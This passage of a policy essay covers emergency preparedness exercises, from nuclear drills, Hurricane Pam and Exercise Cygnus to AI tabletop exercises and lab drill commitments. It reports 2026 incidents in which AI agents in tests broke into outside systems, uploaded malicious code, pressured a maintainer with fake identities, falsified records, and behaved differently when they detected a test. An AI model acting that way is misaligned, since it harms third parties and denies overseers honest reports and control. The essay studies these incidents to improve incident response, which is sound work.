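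Some other indicators also have a red band for an unacceptable loss of safety margin. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) explains that emergency preparedness has none because no risk data links a particular score to the need to shut a plant down. It also says that the NRC generally set the green threshold at a value that about 95% of plants already met. Green therefore means roughly "normal for the industry", even if the industry as a whole is poorly prepared.

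Still, the indicator uses far more evidence than three drills. If staff complete 90 of 100 tasks correctly, the highest plausible failure rate is about 16%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because tasks in the same drill share a crew and a scenario.

Critics doubt that the drills are hard enough. In *Comments on NRC Proposed Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness* (2009), the environmental group Riverkeeper objected that the rules dealt mostly with procedure, and it called for performance standards. When the NRC rejected a petition from NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, it said that most plants already included natural or destructive events in their scenarios. NIRS then asked the NRC for examples of exercises with low-warning disasters such as tornadoes, or with ice storms that block the roads.

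Familiar scenarios could inflate scores, as the tests of airline pilots suggest. Since 2011, federal rules have required scenarios in which participants can't anticipate events, and nuclear plants must vary their exercises over an eight-year cycle. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether these rules are enough.

In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its supervision of nuclear plants, which together with related changes cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC argued that some inspections produced few findings and that plants had strong practices in areas including emergency preparedness. By 2028, plant owners will also take over the mock attacks that test their guards, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Inspectors may find little because plants are well run, or because the inspections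 themselves make plants behave well. Owners who lead their own tests also have a reason to make them easy.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed letting all nuclear plants choose performance-based rules for emergency preparedness, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). As of September, the final rule was due on 26 February 2027 in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

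Performance-based rules work only if staff attempt each task often enough. *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), a draft by the nuclear industry's main trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, would rate a plant green if it missed no more than one objective in two years, with as few as two attempts at each. A plant could fail half its attempts at one objective and stay green. Even if it passed both attempts, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 78%.

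### Hurricane Pam

An organisation can measure its weaknesses accurately and still fail to fix them. In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies spent a week on an exercise about Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. The scenario predicted that 67,000 people would die and that 200,000 to 300,000 would need to be evacuated after the storm. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

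*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, describes an exercise that was delayed for years. Louisiana first asked the federal disaster agency, FEMA, for planning money in August 2000. When funds arrived in 2004, organisers had only six weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to write a plan instead of testing one. They also left evacuation before landfall out of the exercise to save money, partly because other plans already covered it.

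A follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of the $1.5 million it eventually committed to the project. At a transport workshop in late July 2005, participants reported that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% complete. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall, but no level of government followed through. FEMA received a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina arrived.

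The exercise nevertheless helped. Rescuers used its method of moving people from the floodwater to high ground, and survivors received care at medical triage centres that participants had planned. State and local officials quoted in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) said ideas from the exercise had reduced the harm. They had an interest in defending their work, but the Senate investigators, who were highly critical of the preparations, agreed that the exercise had improved the response.

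The lack of transport limited this success. Rescuers left many people on dry ground, where they waited for days without food or water because no vehicles came to collect them. The exercise had identified the need for buses, but the need was only recorded in a draft plan, which did not secure drivers.

### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British simulation of an influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, 14 of them were still incomplete in June 2020, months after COVID-19 had arrived.

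The government set up a board to carry out the work by early 2018. The board missed that deadline, then did not meet for a year from November 2018 while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Some ministers told the Inquiry that those preparations also helped against COVID-19, for example by providing about 15,000 extra staff. The Inquiry accepted some benefits but found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

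In another exercise, Alice, held in February 2016, health officials imagined an outbreak of MERS, a deadly respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had handled its own outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but never did, and nobody completed the briefing or the comparison.

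Implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would still have left gaps in Britain's preparation. The exercise assumed influenza and did not let participants practise stopping the virus early on. No British exercise before COVID-19 tested lockdowns, mass contact tracing or mass testing. The Inquiry concluded that Britain would have been "far better prepared" with regular, broader exercises and proper follow-up. We can't test that judgement, but the lack of a system for mass testing makes it convincing. An AI lab could make the same mistake by fixing every problem from a drill about stolen models while never rehearsing its response to the escape of one of its own agents.

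Britain acted faster after a smaller exercise. In March 2015, hospitals tested whether they could treat several Ebola patients at once and found serious problems. Shortly afterwards, the health service began a programme that set up four specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each. A health official told the Inquiry that the main reason for the programme was the continuing threat from diseases such as MERS, so the exercise was only part of the reason. Setting up eight beds was also much easier than preparing a whole country for a pandemic.

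### Plans that reassure without working

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the Cygnus board had been "reassuring" because a structure was in place to do the work. The sociologist Lee Clarke had described the danger of such reassurance in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He calls plans "fantasy documents" if they claim control over disasters nobody knows how to control, such as a huge oil spill at sea or the aftermath of a nuclear war. These plans reassure the public, and sometimes the planners, without giving anyone the means to carry them out.

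Such plans often seem believable because they compare an unfamiliar disaster with something familiar. An AI lab might claim that it can shut down any model within an hour because its engineers restart ordinary servers in minutes. But in July, OpenAI needed days to find and stop every version of one model. A lab that has never timed a complete shutdown has little basis for promising one within an hour.

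Clarke's idea is easier to apply after a disaster than before it, because an unused plan may look the same whether or not it would work. Not every untested plan is a fantasy, and officials found parts of the Hurricane Pam draft useful even though it was unfinished. But managers can check beforehand whether the resources in a plan exist. It would have been easy to find out in August 2005 whether 600 buses had drivers, and an AI deployer can just as easily call the people its shutdown plan relies on.

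### Making corrections happen

Suppose a timed halt leaves one of 40 copies of an AI agent running because the copy was missing from the official list. A useful entry in the after-action report would make the head of infrastructure responsible for having the list update automatically by 30 April, whereas a recommendation for "better record-keeping" would give nobody a task. On 14 May, a different team would start new copies without warning and check whether responders can stop all of them, and the entry would stay open until they can.

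The named owner matters because when work belongs to a whole department, everyone can easily leave it undone, as happened after Alice. The owner also needs the money and authority to finish the work. A deadline alone is weak, since the Cygnus board missed its deadline. Someone senior should hear about each missed deadline and either provide more staff or accept the risk in writing.

The retest shows whether the correction works. Without it, "90% of corrections closed" is another measure of activity, because an owner can close an item by publishing a document that nobody reads. The Inquiry found that British exercises between 2003 and 2016 kept raising the same problems, including testing, isolation and hospital capacity. A repeated finding should count as a failure of the correction system, even if someone marked the earlier item complete.

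Outside reviewers can notice when an organisation has stopped following up. *National Preparedness* (2020), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that 15 years after Katrina, FEMA had no formal way to track corrections and had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of disasters from 2017 to 2019. FEMA launched a tracking system in June 2022, and GAO closed its recommendation. This is good evidence that outside pressure can produce a tracking system, but not that FEMA now fixes more problems. GAO noted that the system should help "if fully utilized".

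Old findings need to be rechecked too. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), a progress update, promises a "cold case" review of past debrief reports to see whether the follow-up work was finished. An AI lab could do this in an afternoon by retesting five of last year's closed items, chosen at random.

The evidence for these practices comes mainly from organisations that lacked them. Nobody appears to have compared similar organisations with and without named owners or retests, so it's unclear how much each contributes. They still seem worth adopting because naming an owner, setting a date and running a short retest take little effort compared with the exercise that found the problem.

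### Publishing failures

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants governments to publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, except where national security prevents it. Britain's latest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, held its three main days in September and October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), a record of parliamentary business. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promises the full report in winter 2026. The government can reply that it planned a final phase on recovery for 2026 and had already used early findings in the strategy, but the public would still have to wait over a year to fully scrutinise a weakness found on the first day.

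Summaries of at least some exercises can be published faster. The Australian Department of Infrastructure published *Exercise Disconnect and Reconnect* (2025) seven weeks after the 20 October exercise it describes.

One objection to publishing exercise results is that attackers could use them to find weaknesses. The results of the main US national exercises are not public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), and the current exercise concerns cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An AI lab would be foolish to announce that its weekend team cannot revoke a certain kind of credential. It could fix the problem first, then publish how long containment took and how many corrections passed a retest, without describing the flaw. A regulator can also combine results from several companies, as the Bank of England does with its red team drills.

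Secrecy can also keep findings from the people who need them. England's Local Government Association got the Cygnus report only through another body's legal action in 2020, and didn't learn of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing that quarantine might be important would have changed local planning. Even when an organisation can't publish a report, it should send the relevant findings to everyone who would have to respond, including suppliers and the night shift.

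Fear of lawsuits is harder to address because a report that describes a dangerous weakness can become evidence that the company knew about it. State officials sought OpenAI's internal documents after July. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, but that rule doesn't protect an earlier report that warned of the problem. Lawyers may be able to keep some reviews confidential by directing them, but engineers might then never see the results.

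The legal danger is greatest when a company records a serious problem and does nothing about it. Fixing the problem promptly makes harm less likely and weakens any legal case against the company, though the company could still lose in court. Lawmakers could help by giving legal protection to exercise reports that companies share with a regulator, as long as the protection doesn't cover weaknesses the companies knowingly leave unfixed. Without such a rule, some companies may prefer exercises too easy to reveal anything embarrassing.

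## AI emergency exercises held so far and how realistic they are

Companies and governments keep many exercises secret, but the organisers of several AI emergency exercises have published enough detail to compare these exercises with the incidents of 2026. Some gave senior officials decisions they could well face, such as how to respond to an attack before knowing who is behind it. Few dealt with the kind of incident AI companies disclosed repeatedly in 2026, in which AI agents broke into an outsider's systems during a test. None of the organisers describes anyone practising how to stop a running AI system.

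### Four kinds of realism

A vivid story can make an exercise feel realistic, but four other qualities matter more for training:

| Kind of realism | What the exercise needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible cause | An event that could happen with the AI systems and safeguards people use now, or soon will | The scenario depends on an ability that no AI system is close to having |
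| True-to-life information | The incomplete and partly wrong reports that participants would get on duty | An expert explains at the start what is happening |
| Working tools and authority | The real controls, and the people who may order their use | A participant says "we shut it down" and the story moves on |
| Real time pressure | Events that continue while participants think | The story waits until everyone has agreed |

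An exercise can have one of these qualities and lack the rest. A timed shutdown drill uses real tools but may have no scenario, while a group of ministers can discuss a believable attack without using a computer. Which quality matters most depends on what the participants need to learn. An on-call engineer learning to recognise a misbehaving agent needs realistic logs. A minister is unlikely to read logs in an emergency, but needs to practise with advisers who disagree and information that arrives late.

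### Exercises in the United States

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies in 2024. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, they came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies, and from agencies including the FBI and the NSA. They worked through how to share information and cooperate after a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. An executive from the security firm Palo Alto Networks described the scenario as the compromise of a critical AI system, so the system was apparently the attackers' target rather than the cause of the incident.

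CISA's second exercise included operators of critical infrastructure that use AI. It tested a draft of the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, a guide to how companies and governments should work together in such incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises, which included finding weaknesses in industry and government response plans. CISA has also released the scenarios. Its announcements don't include results, such as how long participants took to warn one another.

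On 30 January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic AI risks, held a tabletop exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, in a building where the county's emergency services work. Participants from local public safety agencies, federal agencies and national associations discussed how existing AI tools could make the public distrust first responders or disrupt their operations, causing anything from delays to long shutdowns. In the center's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), its director said that the threat from AI is "outpacing our preparedness".

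The worrying result is weak evidence of how ready the participants were, because the group named no specific gaps and the result suited its campaign. The cause of the emergency was realistic, though, because the organisers used only existing tools and threats that experts expected within a year.

The exercise closest to the events of 2026 took place in Washington on 8 April 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. They then received signs of foreign interference, followed by indications that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people can. Participants played US government bodies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, such as China. As the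 scenario developed, they had to judge incomplete evidence, coordinate with one another and decide how to respond.

One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place" for such events and doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) concludes that current crisis response methods may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI emergencies. The institute didn't publish what the teams decided, so outsiders can't tell which decisions went wrong.

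### RAND's Day After exercises

Much of the public experience with AI emergency exercises comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In October 2025, Girven, a member of the team behind RAND's Day After AGI series, reported that it had held 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios. Participants spent a total of more than 1,400 hours in them. Each session lasts two hours, so about 700 places were filled, or 13 to 14 per session.

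In RAND's exercises, participants usually play the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator leads them through the options. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they decide again. Participants don't have to prepare, so RAND can recruit busy people and repeat the same scenario with different groups.

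*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions of Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. At the start, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. One week later in the story, participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, for no known reason.

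The participants' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the agents were acting alone, participants wanted China to help quickly with locking down networks. Because the United States could hardly do both, participants looked for actions that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A default pause at an AI lab similarly makes sense under more than one explanation of an emergency.

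They also asked which systems the government could shut down individually and whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far.

Smith and colleagues count 17 current or former US officials among the 50 participants, and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Their list has no category for AI company staff. Participants noted that most AI expertise is in the private sector and that the government would need information from the owners of affected networks. Someone who had traced a misbehaving agent at an AI lab could have told them what information to expect and how soon.

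RAND has published several reports on the series under the title *Infinite Potential*. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover ten sessions, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on another scenario in the series, Two Moonshots.

### Exercises in Europe, Canada and Asia

RAND's European branch used the same format for three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which it ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded and promoted, for large-scale cyberattacks. At first, the officials could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this no longer helped once an equally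 capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it, because they had no agreed threshold for what counted as one, a gap Somani and colleagues had also found a year earlier. The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model, so they relied on whatever its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. This conflict of interest is realistic for any country with a national AI champion, and a purely technical scenario would have missed it.

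Less is public about exercises within Britain. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) describes a study of how chatbots and AI-generated content can distort what the public believes during a crisis, which combined 25 interviews with a simulated AI-driven security incident. The researchers too wanted severity thresholds, so that officials know when to escalate.

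In February 2026, a British minister told Parliament that the science department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A member of Parliament also asked how departments coordinate their preparations for such scenarios. On 5 March, another minister replied by describing research on AI behaviour and a fund of up to £27 million, but mentioned no exercises (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Britain may still have held some in secret.

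Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held an exercise with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports that people from government, universities and business took part for a full day, several times as long as a RAND session.

For other countries, the broadest source is a comparison of 24 countries that the World Internet Conference published in Beijing in November 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) checked whether each country had held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since the start of 2024 and whether it had joined a multinational one, but it gives marks only for broader categories. About 40% of the countries earned one of the top two marks for emergency response. A country could earn one without any exercise if it had handled a real AI incident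 and met the other conditions.

The marks for cross-border cooperation are more informative, because a country could earn one of the top two only if it had joined a multinational AI exercise. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries, or at most seven, earned one of those marks. Others may have joined an exercise but lacked the information-sharing agreements or joint warnings that a high mark also requires. Qiao and colleagues used only public sources, including reports from APCERT, a network of computer emergency teams in the Asia-Pacific region. Their marks can't show whether the exercises in China or elsewhere in Asia were realistic.

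### Company exercises

AI companies also hold exercises but publish little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political consequences of an AI catastrophe. They expected the trigger to be a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, and the companies hoped to influence the laws that would follow.

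OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises and do not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders therefore don't know whether either company's on-call staff take part in exercises, whether anyone practises stopping a model, or what the companies have learned. The companies may well run technical drills that they don't discuss with journalists.

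Planning for the political aftermath can help in an emergency because officials who understand the technology will need fewer explanations when time is short. But it mostly prepares a company for what happens after containment. Rehearsing a congressional hearing doesn't give an executive practice in deciding, early on a Sunday morning, whether to stop an expensive test.

### The incidents to compare them with

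The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several similar incidents in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

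Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In late July, staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during one of the institute's tests. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The institute had left internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul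 as AI risk shifts* (MLex, 2026), the institute says no harm resulted, but it changed its testing procedures and saw the incident as part of "a shift in the risk landscape".

The institute later replayed the scenario with Claude Mythos 5 and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. But when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Responders who ask an agent about its intentions may therefore get a reassuring answer that does not reliably predict what it will do.

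The Binance theft began outside any AI company. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the tool, which belonged to Binance; the other steps needed no AI.

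Curi also describes a hacker from China who allegedly used AI tools, including some built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it.

There have been ten incidents, including the one at OpenAI, if we count Google's case as one. Eight began in tests that an AI company or a government institute was running. The ten publicised cases are a biased sample, because companies were probably looking harder for escaped agents after July, and criminals don't disclose how they used AI. But the eight are enough to show that a lab's own test is a realistic cause of such an incident.

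Early signs are also often ambiguous. When staff ask agents to hack a practice target, an attack on a real company looks much like the assigned work. At Binance, an internal AI tool would have had some legitimate access, and a sham job interview presumably looked like any other interview.

The evidence was also often split between organisations. An AI lab has records of its agent's actions, and the victim has records of what happened to its systems. In the British case, the institute had run the test, Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models, and the project's maintainer had received the code and the messages. Any of them could have had part of the explanation without recognising it.

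Unreliable tools or records are less common. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records, commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs, and Binance's attackers took over a tool that Binance staff may have trusted. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, so responders in those cases probably had more dependable logs.

### How the exercises compare

The table below scores the exercises on these four features. "Not stated" means the organiser's public summary doesn't give enough information to score that feature. CISA's published scenarios may contain some of the information missing from its summaries.

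| Exercise | Ambiguous early signs | AI lab or tester as the source | Evidence split between organisations | Unreliable tools or records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, two tabletops | Not stated | Apparently not in the first | Yes, between companies and agencies | Not stated |
| Center for AI Policy | Not stated | Apparently not | Not stated | Partly: emergency services disrupted |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Yes | Yes, possibly | Partly: between government bodies | Not stated |
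| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Partly: obvious attack, unknown attacker | Not stated | Partly: participants raised the problem | Partly: infrastructure compromised |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | Not stated | No: people misused AI models | Not stated | Not stated |
| RAND Europe, three tabletops | Partly: unclear whether it was a crisis | No: criminals misused a model | Yes, between government and developer | Partly: no reliable way to assess the model |
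| British simulation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly: false public information |
| Canada | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's own exercises | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Current exercises for senior officials test fairly realistic scenarios, but the public record contains almost no realistic exercises for the engineers and security staff who would have to contain an incident.

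Most of the causes in these exercises are believable. The South Korean data thefts closely resemble the criminal misuse in RAND's European scenario, and the Binance theft resembles the attack on a company's AI system in CISA's first exercise. But only the Institute for Security and Technology's participants are known to have considered trouble that might have started inside a lab, and that exercise soon moved on to foreign interference and a Chinese breakthrough. That makes sense for people playing the CIA, but it leaves less time for deciding whether an alert is a problem at all, as OpenAI's staff had to do on 27 June with an alert from their own test.

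The information participants get in Robot Insurgency is realistic in one respect, because they spend a week of the story not knowing who attacked. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that they were investigating the same incident. But RAND's participants are told the answer in a briefing, while the two companies had to find it by comparing evidence. Organisers could reproduce that difficulty quite easily by putting participants in two rooms and giving each group half of the evidence.

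RAND's exercises were also somewhat realistic in who made the decisions. Seven participants in Robot Insurgency were current or former senior officials, and two of the four groups included people playing roles they knew first-hand. But nobody outside the room received their orders. An official who decides to isolate a data centre would learn more if someone then had to find out who owns it, who can disconnect it and what else would stop working.

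Time pressure is harder to judge. The Institute for Security and Technology says its participants had to respond in real time, which is more than most organisers report. A two-hour RAND session with 13 people leaves each person about nine minutes to speak, even before subtracting time for briefings, so participants may well feel rushed. But a real incident can move much faster than the discussion. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it. The tabletop exercises in Fairfax County and Washington also took place on weekdays, a Thursday and a Tuesday, and everybody expected them, whereas many of the critical moments at OpenAI fell on weekends.

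### The case for extreme and simple scenarios

Organisers can reasonably defend scenarios that look nothing like 2026, since the goal, as Girven puts it, is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that games are most useful when people don't yet know which factors in a problem matter. They also expect US policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, because AI's effects are too uncertain for lawmakers to deal with in advance. Officials can therefore use an exercise to learn what they would want to have ready, even if a scenario such as Robot Insurgency never happens.

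Extreme scenarios also require decisions that small incidents don't. The test agents that escaped in 2026 broke into companies but apparently injured nobody, so a minister rehearsing that incident would mostly practise being notified. The minister would need a more serious scenario to practise deciding whether to cut off a power station or ask a rival government for help.

Simple exercises are easier to run with many people. RAND would have struggled to fill 700 places if each session had required a copied computer system and three days of preparation. The short format also lets organisers compare how different groups handle the same problem. Participants in all four sessions of Robot Insurgency argued about who was responsible, which suggests that the difficulty came from the situation rather than from one confused group.

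The results partly support this defence. In 2025, RAND's participants concluded that they would struggle to attribute an attack and would depend on private companies for information. Both problems occurred in a real incident in July 2026, although the agents involved came from a company's test and killed no one.

A scenario that starts with a catastrophe leaves out the period when a small action could have prevented it. Robot Insurgency opens by telling participants that 26 people are dead. By the second briefing, many of them think it is nearly too late to do anything, so the main lesson they can draw is that somebody should have prepared earlier. RAND partly corrects for this in some sessions by asking participants what could have prevented the crisis. That is useful for planning, but it tells participants which early events mattered, and real responders have to recognise those events without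 knowing what they will lead to.

Officials who have rehearsed only disasters may also expect a real emergency to be obvious from the start. The emergency at OpenAI began with a few agents going online against the rules. Nobody has tested whether people who took part in any of these exercises handled a later AI incident better than people who hadn't, so both the defence and the criticism of the exercises rest mainly on argument.

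### Preparing for the last incident

Exercises that copy the incidents of 2026 may prepare people for something that won't happen again, because labs have studied those incidents closely and are repairing the weaknesses behind them. The next emergency might involve a pathogen, a stolen model or a supplier's faulty update. Staff who have practised only for an escaped test agent could look for one where none exists.

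The UK AI Security Institute's experience shows that even specialists in AI risk find it hard to predict what will cause an incident. The European exercises, which the institute helped to develop, concerned criminals who misuse a model. RAND published the results on 1 July. Later that month, agents in the institute's own test pressured a stranger to accept malicious code, and no criminal was involved. The exercises were for senior government policymakers, so nobody should have expected them to prepare the institute's testers.

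The Binance theft three months later had a different source, so a company that had spent August and September rehearsing an escape from its own tests would have prepared for the wrong one. The rehearsals could still have taught its staff to doubt a tool that was behaving oddly under a valid login, and to ask outsiders what they had seen. Both kinds of incident produce ambiguous signs, although they unfold very differently.

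This is a good reason to copy the recurring features and change the story around them, as the pilots with varied practice did. The features may need replacing too, because they come from about ten incidents in one year, nearly all of them involving computer intrusions. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, the first signs might come from hospitals, the evidence might be split between doctors and an AI company that has never worked with them, and halting the model would not help people already infected.

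Better monitoring could also make some early signs less ambiguous, while other evidence becomes harder to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its incident with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often but more often produced text stating that they were being tested. An organiser who uses a live model as the adversary may therefore have the same problem as in unannounced drills with people, because a model that detects the exercise may not behave as it would in a real emergency.

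## What labs, governments and deployers should each practise

Each organisation should start by practising the decisions that only it can make. Most of the published AI exercises are tabletop exercises for senior officials, who can't revoke an agent's credentials themselves. An engineer at an AI lab can't decide that a hospital should go back to paper records.

### What labs have promised

Lab staff need to practise three tasks that only the lab can carry out: finding and halting every copy of a model on its machines, refusing to restart its tests too early, and taking outsiders' complaints seriously enough to check their evidence against its own agents' records.

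In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned for an internal advisory group to call for safety drills, and recommended at least one a year. The company wanted the drills to build "muscle memory", settle its default responses to foreseeable emergencies, and test whether those responses would hold up under pressure from its business and culture.

Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed "Deprioritize safety drills" in its change log. The company explained that it was moving to continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards, which it considered more durable. A repaired safeguard does keep working after staff forget their training, but testing safeguards gives responders no practice. The framework also suggests, as possible evidence that human oversight works, studies in which people with the right expertise reliably understand a monitor's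 warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Such studies would test whether responders act on warnings as well as understand them. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff understood much of a warning but let the activity continue.

Anthropic's promise to run exercises also disappeared from its main safety policy. A 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* named three scenarios: pausing training when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, a security incident involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a severe flaw in a model already in use. It continued, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the governance commitments in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026 don't mention exercises.

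Neither change proves that a company stopped holding drills. OpenAI told Axios in October that it holds preparedness exercises. Anthropic's plan for complying with California law describes how it would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). But outsiders lose a way to check whether drills take place. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, and a reviewer has less reason to ask about drills that the policy doesn't promise.

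Neither company promised in these policies to publish drill results. Anthropic could publish them in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and which it intends to be candid about its "state of preparedness". It could include the number of drills, the slowest containment time and the share of corrections that passed a retest.

### What the law requires of labs

Several governments now require large AI developers to plan for serious incidents and report them. The table draws mainly on *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares China's rules with those in Europe and the United States.

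| Rules | Plan | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and carry out a similar framework | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Set risk tiers based on what models can do, and safeguards for each | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

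The EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding rules. Illinois has passed SB 315, which is similar to California's law and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

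The California, New York and EU rules impose duties to plan, assess and report. Zhang and colleagues mention no duty to hold exercises in their account of these rules, so a lab could apparently comply with them by having a well-written plan that nobody has tried.

SB 53 may even discourage labs from promising drills. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that companies could face financial penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. A lab that promises quarterly drills in its framework therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor without such a promise avoids. Lawmakers could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to hold drills. Until then, the auditors in Illinois could ask to see drill records.

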